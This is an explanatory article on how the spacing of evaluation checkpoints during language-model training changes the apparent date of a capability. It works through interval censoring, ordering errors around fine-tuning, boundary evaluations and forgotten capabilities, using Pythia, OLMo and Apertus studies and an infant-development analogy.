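# How evaluation frequency affects when capabilities seem to appear during AI training

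## Checkpoints, evaluations and training interventions

A large language model learns over many training steps. At each step, the model predicts a batch of text, and an algorithm measures the errors and slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce them. Developers and researchers cannot test every ability at every step, so they test the model at a limited number of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The recorded date of a capability is therefore the date of the first test that showed it, though the model may have had the capability for some time.

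The delay often does little harm, but it matters when the training changes in the meantime. In a hypothetical run, a developer tests a model for a capability at steps 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000, and starts fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) at step 9,000. The capability arises at step 8,500. Because the last test before fine-tuning didn't detect it and the first test afterward did, readers may credit the fine-tuning, even though the model could already do the task 500 steps before fine-tuning began.

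The onset of the capability is the step at which it is first present, here 8,500. Its first detection is the first evaluated checkpoint at which the test shows it, here 12,000. The evaluation schedule is the set of steps at which the developer runs the test. The onset interval runs from the last test without the capability to the first test with it, here from 8,000 to 12,000, and the schedule can establish only that the onset falls in this interval. Fine-tuning also began in this interval, after the onset. Concluding that the capability came after the fine-tuning is therefore an ordering error, which means placing the onset on the wrong side of a change to training.

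A capability that first shows up after a change to training may have come from that change, or it may have been there already. A developer who wrongly blames fine-tuning for a harmful behavior will rewrite the fine-tuning data, and may then find the same behavior in the next model because it came from the earlier training.

### Training stages and interventions

Language models usually go through several kinds of training. Pre-training comes first and typically takes most of the computation. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a body of text that, for recent open models, contains trillions of tokens. Mid-training continues the same prediction task on a smaller, more selective body of text, often while the developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (Ashoff and Rodu, 2026) describes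 mid-training for OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 ran mid-training three times, lowering the learning rate to zero over each run, and averaged the three resulting models. The final OLMo 2 model therefore does not correspond to any step of any single run, which makes it hard to say when its abilities appeared.

Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to imitate example answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing the text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right.

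Developers vary this sequence. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. Between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, OLMo 3's developers added direct preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The developers of Apertus, a pair of open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters (weights), added a stage after pre-training that taught the models to handle longer texts, increasing the length over four phases.

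An intervention is a deliberate change to training at a known step, whether it starts a new stage or occurs within one. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the developers doubled the batch size, the amount of text per step, partway through pre-training. At 13.5 trillion tokens, they switched to a data mixture drawn from their highest-quality sources and began lowering the learning rate at the same time. A capability with its onset shortly after that point might be partly due to the new data, the lower learning rate, both or neither. Even testing at every step could not separate the effects of the two changes, because they began together.

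An intervention does not always visibly change test scores. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, unlike the smaller one, showed no large jump in its scores after 13.5 trillion tokens, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that its learning rate had been too low all along. At one point in the larger model's run, the measured error became an invalid number, probably because of a hardware fault, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the steps. Such an accident is not an intervention, because nobody chose it, but one that goes unnoticed could also alter what a model learns.

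Researchers can also add an intervention to a run that has already finished. Pythia is a suite of models that the research group EleutherAI and its collaborators trained for the study of training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) returned four of these models to their checkpoint at step 133,000 of 143,000, 21 billion tokens before the end of training. They resumed training on the same text, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. On a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, the retrained models gave fewer stereotyped answers than the originals. Readers know exactly when this intervention began and have a checkpoint from immediately before it, while outsiders studying commercial training runs seldom have either.

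### Saving, publishing and testing

How precisely anyone can date a capability depends on how often the developer saves the weights, how many of the saved copies the developer publishes, and how many of the available copies somebody tests. Developers save weights partly so that a failed run can restart from the latest copy, but the copies are large. At two bytes per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, not counting the extra data that a restart requires. Publishing the copies also requires hosting and documentation. Testing them takes computing time and sometimes a lot of labor. For each trait they studied, Moskvoretskii and colleagues drew 200 passages of text per checkpoint for evaluation alone, and a second language model then scored them.

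According to Ashoff and Rodu, Ai2 saved the weights of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at least every 1,000 steps and published 267 checkpoints. Ashoff and Rodu tested 30 of these, half from pre-training and half from mid-training. The number of saved checkpoints can be estimated from a side experiment for Apertus, in which Hernández-Cano and colleagues replayed the first 20,000 steps of OLMo 2's training and counted 40 billion tokens. At that rate, 1,000 steps cover 2 billion tokens, so a run of 4 trillion tokens yields about 2,000 saved checkpoints. Ai2 therefore published roughly one in seven of the checkpoints it saved, and Ashoff and Rodu tested roughly one in seventy.

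How easily the missing detail can be recovered depends on which of these points it was lost at. If the developer in the invented run had saved a checkpoint at step 8,900 without testing it, one more test would correct the record. Outsiders can do the same with any published checkpoint. If nobody saved the weights, someone has to repeat part of the training with the same data in the same order. Biderman and colleagues released the tools for doing this with Pythia, but such releases are rare.

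Pythia also has the most carefully planned schedule of the open suites. Its developers saved each model at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. This gave 154 checkpoints per model, far more than any other suite offered at the time. Biderman and colleagues compared suites by the model with the fewest checkpoints in each, and counted 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT. GPT-2, GPT-3 and T5 had one each, which is too few to show when during training a capability appeared.

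Step counts do not compare well across models, because the amount of text in a step can differ greatly. It can also change within a single run. For the smaller Apertus model, 210 billion tokens took about 50,000 steps before the batch size doubled and about 25,000 afterwards. A better measure is the share of all training tokens processed between two checkpoints, which the table gives for four models. The last column shows what happened when researchers chose which checkpoints to test.

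| Model | Training tokens | Interval between checkpoints | Share of training per interval | Longest gap in one evaluation schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, after step 1,000 | 300 billion | 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) | 0.7% | 35% |
| OLMo 2 1B, as saved | 4 trillion | at most 1,000 steps (2 billion tokens) | 0.05% | positions not listed |
| OLMo 3 7B, as published | 5.9 trillion | about 4 billion tokens | 0.07% | about 49% |
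| Apertus 8B, as published | 15 trillion | about 210 billion tokens | 1.4% | about 20% |

The Pythia gap of 35% comes from *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024), a study of how well models repeat a list they have just read. It tested 18 checkpoints, with none between steps 50,000 and 100,000. The OLMo 3 and Apertus gaps come from the persona study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who tested 17 OLMo 3 checkpoints and 15 Apertus checkpoints. Both studies sensibly concentrated their tests early in training, when the researchers expected most of the change, and ran few tests later. But a reader who knows only that OLMo 3 has a checkpoint every 4 billion tokens would badly overestimate how precisely the persona study could date something that arose in the second half of the run.

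Other studies have tested far more of the available checkpoints. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examined its Pythia models at all 154 checkpoints. Coverage can also vary between models within one study. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which looked at how models handle words with several meanings, covered all 154 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million parameters, but only 20 checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter model.

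Checkpoints with a small average interval can still miss a change if they are in the wrong place. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured when models begin to prefer correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". In Pythia this began at or before about 100 million tokens, or around step 48, and the closely spaced early checkpoints captured it. OLMo 3 has a much finer schedule than Pythia as a share of training, but its developers released no checkpoints early enough to show the same change. The earliest OLMo 3 checkpoint in the persona study is at 4.2 billion tokens, about forty times the token count by which the preference had appeared in Pythia.

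Apertus has a similar blind spot. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a character trait such as flattery. In OLMo 3 they could extract the vectors after 0.22% of pre-training. In Apertus they found vectors at the very first published checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through. The onset there could lie anywhere in the first 210 billion tokens, and the published checkpoints cannot narrow it further. (How to choose the spacing in advance is a question of design, which comes later.)

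### Two senses of emergence

Researchers often call the appearance of a capability "emergence", a word with two easily confused meanings. Emergence with scale means that larger models have a capability that smaller ones lack, usually when compared at the end of their training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues for this usage. Emergence during training means that a capability appears in a single model when it is compared across successive training steps.

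Biderman and colleagues examined whether Pythia models answer questions more accurately when the relevant terms occur often in the training text. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, the link appeared only after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. It was largely absent from smaller models.

Baherwani and colleagues studied the two together more systematically. They used five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each that differed only in their random starting weights. One of the tasks was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. They counted a capability as present once the model's most likely next token was the correct one. To find the onset among a run's 154 checkpoints, they tested one in the middle, discarded the half that could not contain the onset, and repeated this on the remaining half, which takes about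 eight tests instead of 154. This works only if a model never loses a capability after gaining it, and they checked that this held. They dated the onset to the midpoint between the last checkpoint without the capability and the first with it, so from step 1,000 onwards their dates are off by at most 500 steps.

On the number task, all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, while some runs of the smaller models never learned it. Runs of the same size learned it at quite different steps, but larger models learned it earlier on average. This suggests a possible connection between the two kinds of emergence. Some small models may lack a capability at the end of training only because they weren't trained for long enough. The connection is not settled, though. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* also used Pythia, and found that abilities tended to develop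 after about the same number of tokens at every size. Different tests may explain part of the discrepancy, since Baherwani and colleagues looked for the step at which a single answer became correct, while the circuit study tracked a graded score. Researchers also disagree more broadly about how much of the suddenness of emergence comes from the choice of metric.

Ordering errors like the one in the hypothetical run arise only when studying emergence during training. If a capability appears before fine-tuning begins but is first tested afterward, it can seem to have appeared after fine-tuning began. This error can't occur when comparing finished models of different sizes, because the comparison includes no point at which fine-tuning began. From here on, emergence means the appearance of a capability during one run.

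## How a sparse schedule changes the apparent date of a capability

When a test first detects a capability, the onset could lie anywhere after the previous evaluation. Statisticians call this interval censoring: an event happened between two observations, and nobody saw exactly when. (Cancer trials have the same problem, because doctors look for tumor growth only at scheduled scans.)

Simple formulas show how late a first detection is likely to be. They assume that the test never gives a wrong result, that the model keeps a capability once it has it, and that the onset does not depend on the evaluation schedule. None of these assumptions always holds, but the formulas show how much error the spacing alone causes.

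### Evenly spaced evaluations

Suppose a developer evaluates a model every D steps, and a capability arises u steps after an evaluation. The next evaluation detects it, D − u steps after it arose. If the onset is unrelated to the schedule, every value of u from 0 to D is equally likely, so the delay is D/2 on average and D at most.

The midpoint of the onset interval is a better estimate. It lies D/2 steps after the earlier evaluation, so its error is D/2 − u steps, at most D/2 in either direction. These errors average to zero, and their typical size is D/4.

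In the hypothetical run described earlier, D is 4,000 and the onset is at step 8,500, so first detection at step 12,000 is 3,500 steps late. The midpoint, step 10,000, is only 1,500 steps late, but it still falls after fine-tuning began at step 9,000. Reporting both ends of the interval is therefore safer than reporting any single date.

When evaluations are unevenly spaced, the average gap understates the average delay in detecting a capability. Take a run of 20,000 steps with nine gaps of 1,000 steps and one of 11,000. The average gap is 2,000 steps, which would mean an average delay of 1,000 steps if the gaps were equal. But a capability that is equally likely to appear at any step has a 55% chance of appearing in the long gap, where the delay averages 5,500 steps. The average delay over the whole run is therefore 3,250 steps. In general, it is the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice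 the length of the run. The persona study of OLMo 3 had one gap that covered about 49% of training. A trait that arose there would, on average, go undetected for about a quarter of the run.

### Logarithmic spacing

Much of what a model learns comes early, so researchers often space checkpoints logarithmically, with each one at a fixed multiple r of the step before. Pythia's developers used r = 2 up to step 512. If a capability appears at step t, between evaluations at steps s and rs, it is first detected at rs/t times the true step, a factor of at most r. If the onset is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval on a logarithmic scale, the median factor is √r. The interval's geometric midpoint, s√r, is within a factor of √r of the true step. With doubling, first detection comes at up to twice the true step and typically at about 1.4 times it.

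When the step number doubles from one checkpoint to the next, the gaps between checkpoints grow as training goes on. Between steps 256 and 512, a first detection can be at most 256 steps late. Pythia's developers switched from doubling to a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. If they had kept doubling, the gap between steps 65,536 and 131,072 would have covered almost half the run.

For *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small language models on 1 billion tokens and saved 30 checkpoints of each. The checkpoints were 1 million tokens apart between 1 million and 10 million tokens, 10 million apart from there to 100 million, and 100 million apart after that. A change just after 10 million tokens could therefore go unseen until the 20 million checkpoint, at almost twice its true token count, while one just after 90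 million could appear at 100 million, at most 1.11 times its true count.

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on at each point. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, the head attends to "B" and makes the model more likely to predict it. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for induction heads in three models, using at most ten checkpoints of each. The study happens to include a check on its own dates for when these heads formed. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as to an average other token.

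Xu tested Pythia 1B at 1.1 billion tokens, where no head qualified as an induction head, and next at 6.3 billion, where at least three did. Xu therefore dates the induction heads to about 6 billion tokens, but on this schedule that date could be late by a factor of up to 5.9. In a separate check of background noise, Xu measured the model at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and the strongest head already scored 125. At least one head had therefore qualified by about a third of the stated token count.

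### Onsets before the first checkpoint

Sometimes the earliest available checkpoint already shows the capability. In pre-training, researchers can usually assume that the random weights at step 0 lacked it, so the onset interval runs from step 0 to that checkpoint. The apparent onset can be late by at most the length of that interval, but it could be any multiple of the true onset. A capability first seen at 20 billion tokens might have arisen at 10 billion or at 10 million.

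Induction heads in the OLMo family are one example. Olsson and colleagues, and later Aoyama and Wilcox, had found that induction heads form between 64 million and 3 billion tokens into training. Aoyama and colleagues note that the first checkpoint for the OLMo models they considered was at 4 billion tokens, probably after the heads had formed. They judged Pythia to be the only suitable family of published models. Xu found that induction heads were also already present at the first published checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, of OLMoE, an OLMo variant that passes each token through only a few of its many subnetworks.

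It's harder to say when induction appeared in OLMo 1B, whose first checkpoint is at 2 billion tokens. Xu puts it at about 10 billion tokens, the next checkpoint tested. If that is right, induction appeared after the first checkpoint, so the checkpoints cover its onset. But the paper is inconsistent, because it also counts one of the three final induction heads as formed by 2 billion tokens.

Aoyama and colleagues provide another way to estimate the date. They varied the number of sequences per training step (B) and the length of each sequence in tokens (C), and recorded when induction heads began to form. The token count N at that point closely followed a formula:

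N ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) gives a sequence length of 4,096 tokens, and Xu's step and token counts imply about 2.1 million tokens per step, or 512 sequences. With these values, the formula predicts that induction heads started to form at about 0.7 billion tokens, around step 330, which is before the first checkpoint at step 1,000.

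This may not contradict Xu's date. Aoyama and colleagues looked for the start of the rise, and Xu looked for heads that had passed a high threshold, so the heads may have begun to form before the first checkpoint and passed the threshold after it. The formula isn't enough to confirm this, and OLMo 1B's batch size is at the upper end of the range Aoyama and colleagues studied.

A developer who still has the code and data can recreate missing early checkpoints. Ai2 did this for a newer model, according to its *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints*. After the original training, Ai2 generated checkpoints every 1,000 steps over a span of 37,000 steps. These checkpoints help date many early changes. But 1,000 steps of that model cover about 2 billion tokens, so anything that formed within the first billion would still fall between the start of training and step 1,000.

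### Gradual changes that look sudden

Wide spacing can also make a change look more abrupt than it was. Suppose a score climbs steadily over w steps and then levels off, while the evaluations are D steps apart. If w is shorter than D, the chance that an evaluation falls within the climb is w/D. If none does, the scores go straight from the old level to the new one, just as they would if the change had happened in a single step. With evaluations every 4,000 steps, a climb lasting 1,000 steps looks instantaneous three times out of four. A jump between two consecutive evaluations therefore sets a maximum for how long the change took, but no minimum.

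Xu found a jump of this kind in OLMo 1B while studying attention sinks. These are attention heads that put a large part of their attention on the first token, whatever the text is about. No heads in OLMo 1B were attention sinks at 52 billion tokens, 7.4% were at 117 billion, and 70.3% were at 264 billion. The share later settled at 80.9%. Xu describes the change as a sharp phase transition, in contrast to gradual ramps in Pythia 1B and OLMoE, but acknowledges that the true change could be sharper or smoother than it looks. (An attention sink is an internal feature and not a capability, but the problem of dating it is the same.)

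The jump in OLMo 1B is weaker evidence of a sharp transition than it appears. If the share had risen steadily between 117 and 264 billion tokens, it would have grown by 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens. Pythia's share grew by about 0.48 points per billion between 6 and 80 billion tokens, and OLMoE's by 0.46 between 20 and 104 billion. The OLMo data are therefore compatible with a rise no faster than the two that Xu calls gradual. OLMo's rise looks much steeper on a logarithmic scale because it came later in training, when the same number of tokens takes up less of the axis. Measurements inside the gap would be needed to tell whether the rise was sudden in any stronger sense.

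Xu describes the two checkpoints, at steps 56,000 and 126,000, as adjacent published ones, but Ai2 announced in its model card for OLMo 1B that there was a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. If Ai2 released them all, there are 69 more between these two, and testing a handful would show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

Wide spacing between measurements can also hide a sudden change. Pediatric growth charts show height as a smooth curve, but they rely on measurements taken months apart. *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (Adolph, Robinson and colleagues, 2008) describes work by Lampl and colleagues, who measured infants every day and found that an infant could grow 1.65 centimeters in one day and then not at all for days or weeks. Joining distant points tends to smooth out changes in a measurement with many possible values, but if the measurement can only be "present" or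 "absent", wide spacing tends to make the change look like a single clean step.

### A daily record of infant motor skills

Adolph and colleagues measured how quickly this distortion sets in. They gave the parents of 11 infants a checklist of 32 motor skills, such as sitting without support, crawling and walking. At the end of each day, the parents used written criteria to record which skills their child had performed. Standing, for example, required balancing for three seconds without holding on to anything. Most families kept this up for about a year. Each series of entries followed one skill in one infant. The researchers excluded any series with more than two missing days in a row or with 5% or more of its entries missing, which left 261 series.

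The researchers then thinned the series by deleting observations to imitate a sparser schedule. They kept every second day, every third day, and so on up to every 31st day. For each spacing, they tried every possible starting day, because the starting day can affect the results. They filled each gap by assuming that nothing had changed since the last remaining observation. Including the originals, there were 129,456 series.

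In the daily records, only 15.7% of the series showed a single abrupt change. In the rest, the infant switched between showing the skill and not showing it 3 to 72 times before the skill settled. One infant switched 21 times between standing and not standing, while another stood every day after first standing. With observations two weeks apart, these two records looked the same.

At weekly spacing, 51.2% of the variable series looked like single steps. At monthly spacing, 91.4% did, which brought the share among all series to 92.7%. Sensitivity to these switches fell most steeply with the first reductions in frequency. *Sampling Development*, a later article by Adolph and Robinson (2011), reports that it dropped from 100% to 57% when sampling went from every day to every second day.

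To measure timing errors for skills that came and went, the researchers defined onset using a running score. Each day the score kept 80% of its previous value and gained one point if the infant had performed the skill, so it approached 5 if the infant performed the skill every day. The researchers counted the skill as stable once the score passed 75% of that maximum, then traced the score back to its last low point to find the onset. A score starting from zero needs seven successful days in a row to pass the threshold, so a single success in a daily record does not count as an onset.

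They also shuffled the days within each two-week block, 25 times per series, to get a wider range of realistic records. The table compares the resulting errors with the average delay that the formula for even spacing predicts. (Because these records are accurate only to the day, the prediction is (D − 1)/2 instead of D/2.)

| Days between observations | Predicted average delay | Average error in onset age | Errors of more than 14 days | Estimates that were late |
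|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 days | 4.31 days | not given | not given |
| 7 | 3 days | 6.31 days | 7.7% | 34.3% |
| 20 | 9.5 days | 11.06 days | 21.4% | not given |
| 30 | 14.5 days | 15.06 days | 37.5% | 59.0% |

The 4.31-day error at daily spacing comes entirely from the shuffling. At 20- and 30-day spacing, the errors are close to the prediction, even though it assumes that a skill stays once it has appeared, and these skills did not always do so. Some individual errors were much larger than the average, the largest being 109 days.

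Most of the added errors were late estimates. With observations every second day, 20.1% of estimates were early and 19.5% were late. As the spacing increased, the share of late estimates rose to 59.0%, while the share of early ones stayed about the same. The formula predicts no early estimates. They can arise when an observation falls on a day when the infant manages a skill that is not yet stable, because the thinned record then counts the skill as present until the next observation.

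The same applies to language models. The delay in detecting a capability depends on how far apart the evaluations are, regardless of what is developing it. With few evaluations, a yes/no record will tend to show a single step even if the capability came and went several times. Researchers can also thin any dense record of checkpoints, leaving out some of the results to see how a sparser schedule changes the apparent date.

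The specific numbers do not transfer to AI training, because days of infancy cannot be converted into training steps. The rapid loss of detail also reflects how often these infants gained and lost a skill. Adolph and colleagues suggest that infants learning a movement are working close to the limit of their ability and so succeed only on some days. There is no reason to expect a model's capabilities to come and go at a similar rate. The observations also differ, since a parent recorded whether the infant performed the skill at any time that day, while a checkpoint stores the model at one instant.

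Models are in some ways easier to study than children, because a researcher can return to a saved checkpoint, while a parent can't return to a day that nobody recorded. A researcher can also test the same checkpoint a hundred times, which helps separate real changes from noise in the test. Adolph and Robinson warn that repeated testing may teach children the right answer or bore them, but testing a checkpoint doesn't change its weights.

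### Capabilities that appear and vanish

Evaluations can miss a capability that lasts only a short time. If a model has the capability for L steps and the evaluations are D steps apart, with L shorter than D, the chance of missing it is 1 − L/D. For example, evaluations every 4,000 steps have a 75% chance of missing a capability that lasts 1,000 steps. If a missed capability later returns for good, its return will look like its first appearance.

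The best-controlled evidence that a capability can disappear comes from small models. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input without changing the weights. They showed models labeled images of handwritten characters and trained them to label one more character at the end. The models could do this either by finding a matching character in the input and copying its label, or by memorizing each character's label.

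The researchers used two tests to distinguish in-context learning from memorization. In one, they assigned new labels at random, so only a model that read the examples could do better than chance. In the other, the examples contained no matching character, so the model had to rely on memory. During training, accuracy on the in-context learning test rose and then fell, while memorization slowly improved. Training error fell throughout, so a developer who watched only training error would not have noticed the decline in in-context learning.

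An earlier study by Chan and colleagues used the same settings and reported no such decline, but it stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. The timing of the last evaluation therefore matters as well as the gaps between evaluations, because a capability that is still present at the last evaluation may later disappear.

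The effect appeared in models of different depths, with different amounts of data, and when Singh and colleagues replaced the images with inputs derived from the vocabulary of LLaMA, a family of language models. A penalty on large weights, which many developers use anyway, seemed to prevent it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) cites several later papers on the effect, including one on models that learn linear regression from examples. These experiments don't show that large language models lose in-context learning. Singh and colleagues did not train any, and they suggest that natural text may delay the loss because it contains many rare words as well as a few very common ones.

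Attention heads in a larger language model can perform a function only temporarily. Xu found that the two strongest induction heads in OLMoE at 20 billion tokens scored above 150 then, but 3 or less by the end of training. Other heads had become induction heads in the meantime, so the model could still continue repeated patterns. Someone who tracked only the original two could have concluded that the model had lost the ability.

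There is also evidence from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, trained three models from the Qwen2.5 family with each method, saved eight checkpoints per run, and tested them on mathematics and science questions. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly at some checkpoint but got wrong at the last one. Depending on the model, the training method and the set of questions, these made up between 6.4% and 56.1% of all questions. (The paper's abstract presents these figures as shares of the final errors, but its definition and results give them as shares of all questions.)

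Guessing probably contributes a lot to the highest figures, which come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions. A model that guessed independently at each of eight checkpoints would get 90% of the questions right at least once and 25% right at the last checkpoint, so 65% would count as forgotten. The 7-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning came fairly close to this pattern, with 81.4% right at least once and 25.3% right at the end. Li and colleagues always took the most likely next token, which removes the randomness of sampling, but a small change in the weights can still flip a low-confidence answer.

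Guessing is a weaker explanation for the mathematics questions, which are usually not multiple choice. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level problems, the share was between 15.0% and 19.0%. A further experiment suggests that the checkpoints differed in which problems they could solve. For each competition problem, Li and colleagues compared 64 answers from the final checkpoint with 64 answers spread across all eight checkpoints. The mixed set contained at least one correct answer more often, by over 19 percentage points on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by over 4 points on the 2025 problems. Spreading the answers would have made no difference if every checkpoint had been equally likely to solve each problem.

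The amount of forgetting measured this way depends on the evaluation schedule. Each additional checkpoint gives the model another chance to answer a question correctly, so the share it got right at least once can only stay the same or grow. With two checkpoints instead of eight, Li and colleagues would have found less forgetting in the same training runs. Forgetting is also hard to see in overall scores, because reinforcement learning and fine-tuning often raised a model's total score even as it lost some of the questions it used to get right. For OpenR1-7B, a fine-tuned model that Li and colleagues compared with its original version, the OlympiadBench score rose from 42.5% to 56.6%. But on 9.2% of all the questions in the set, the original was right and the fine-tuned model was wrong.

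## When a sparse schedule can reverse the order of two events

As before, assume that the test makes no errors and that the model keeps a capability once it has it. Assume also that the developer knows the step at which the intervention began. The first detection of a capability can then come after its onset but never before it, and this determines which ordering errors a sparse schedule can cause.

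### One capability and one intervention

Suppose a capability emerges in the model at time t, a test first detects it at time f, and an intervention starts at time x. The test cannot detect a capability that does not exist yet, so f is never earlier than t.

If the capability arose after the intervention began, its first detection also comes after that, so the developer gets the order right. If the capability arose first, a test run between the two events detects it before the intervention begins, and the order is again right. Without such a test, the capability is first detected after the intervention began and seems to have followed it.

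Dating capabilities by first detection can therefore make one that appeared before the intervention seem to have appeared after it, but not the reverse. Every error makes the intervention look responsible for something the model could already do. The errors all go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out over many runs. A review of a hundred fine-tuning runs with sparse schedules could overestimate, but not underestimate, how many capabilities appeared after fine-tuning began.

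The probability of an error depends on the lead d, the number of steps by which the capability precedes the intervention. Suppose the developer tests every D steps, and the intervention is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests. A span of d steps then contains a test with probability d/D, or with certainty if d is at least D. So

P(error) = 1 − d/D if d is less than D, and 0 otherwise.

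| Steps between tests | Lead of 500 steps | Lead of 1,000 | Lead of 2,000 | Lead of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4,000 | 88% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 8,000 | 94% | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| Any spacing, plus a boundary evaluation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A boundary evaluation tests the last checkpoint before the intervention begins. Any capability that arose earlier is present in that checkpoint, so one extra test removes the error. Testing more often is much less efficient. Going from every 4,000 steps to every 2,000 doubles the number of tests and still leaves a 75% chance of misplacing a capability that arose 500 steps before the intervention. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) includes a boundary evaluation. The researchers tested their starting model before training and again after 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125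 iterations.

The formula averages over all possible test timings. In an actual run, the developer knows when the tests took place, so the risk of a reversal depends on the number of steps between the last test before the intervention and the intervention itself. In the hypothetical run described earlier, the last test before fine-tuning came at step 8,000 and fine-tuning began at step 9,000. A capability that arose in those 1,000 steps would first be detected at step 12,000 and would seem to have followed fine-tuning. If onsets are equally likely anywhere between the tests at 8,000 and 12,000, a quarter of the capabilities first detected at 12,000 arose before fine-tuning. The share would be smaller if fine-tuning produces new capabilities, because more of the onsets would then come after it began.

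Uneven spacing can make this error more likely. If the earlier example run of 20,000 steps had equal gaps of 2,000 steps, a lead of 2,000 steps would always be safe. But it has nine gaps of 1,000 steps and one of 11,000, so an intervention that is equally likely to begin anywhere in the run has a 45% chance of beginning at least 2,000 steps into the long gap, where the error occurs.

### Relaxing the assumptions

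Dating a capability to the midpoint of its onset interval can make it appear too late or too early. In the hypothetical run, the capability arose before fine-tuning, but the midpoint date of step 10,000 still placed it after. If fine-tuning instead begins at step 11,000, a capability that arises at step 11,500 is also dated to step 10,000 and seems to have come first.

If tests are D steps apart and one event leads the other by d steps, midpoint dates put the two in the wrong order with probability 1/2 − d/D, which reaches zero when d is half of D. With tests every 4,000 steps and a lead of 500, the probability is 37.5% whichever event came first. Dating by first detection gives the wrong order 87.5% of the time if the capability came first and never if the intervention did. Midpoint dates are wrong less often overall, but they can hide a real effect of the intervention as well as suggest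 a false one. The midpoint dates that Baherwani and colleagues used could put a capability and an intervention in the wrong order only if the two were less than 500 steps apart.

A boundary evaluation gives a weaker guarantee when a capability comes and goes. Suppose a model has a capability from step 8,200 to step 8,700, loses it, and regains it at step 9,500. A boundary evaluation at step 9,000 doesn't detect the capability, so it seems to have first arisen after fine-tuning began. The opposite error is possible if the developer wants to know when the model acquired the capability for good. A test at step 8,500 would detect the capability during its brief first appearance, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the model had acquired it for good before fine-tuning.

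One precaution against dating a capability too early is to require several successes in a row. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) counted a task as learned only if accuracy was at least 50% at three consecutive checkpoints, and used the first of the three as the date. Dates can also be too early if a model can sometimes pass the test without having the capability.

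### Two capabilities

Suppose that capability A arose before capability B, and that the developer tests for both at the same steps. Any test late enough to detect B is also late enough to detect A, so B can't be detected first. At worst, they tie because the same checkpoint is the first to show both. The chance of a tie is 1 − d/D, the same as the chance of an error with an intervention.

Two events can appear in the wrong order when they are measured on different schedules. During reinforcement learning, the developer can log the reward (the score that the model's answers receive) at every step, because training computes it anyway. An expensive test might run only every 5,000 steps. Suppose a model learns to solve a type of problem at step 6,000, and its reward starts to climb at step 7,000. The model fails the test at step 5,000 and passes it at step 10,000. The reward therefore seems to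 start climbing 3,000 steps before the model can solve the problems, when it actually starts 1,000 steps after. If the model is equally likely to learn the skill at any point between two tests, a lead of 1,000 steps has an 80% chance of being reversed.

The error with interventions has the same cause. We know the exact step at which an intervention starts, just as we do for a change in a reward logged at every step, but we can't detect a new capability until the next test. The event measured more often therefore tends to look too early relative to the other.

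Two capabilities can be detected in the wrong order even when both are tested equally often, if the tests fall at different steps. Suppose capability A appears d steps before capability B, and each is tested every D steps, with unrelated starting points. Each first detection is then late by anything from 0 to D steps, and the order reverses if A's delay exceeds B's by more than d. The probability of this is (1 − d/D)²/2, which is 28% for tests every 4,000 steps and a lead of 1,000 steps. Running both tests at the same steps prevents reversals, but both capabilities may still be first detected at the same step.

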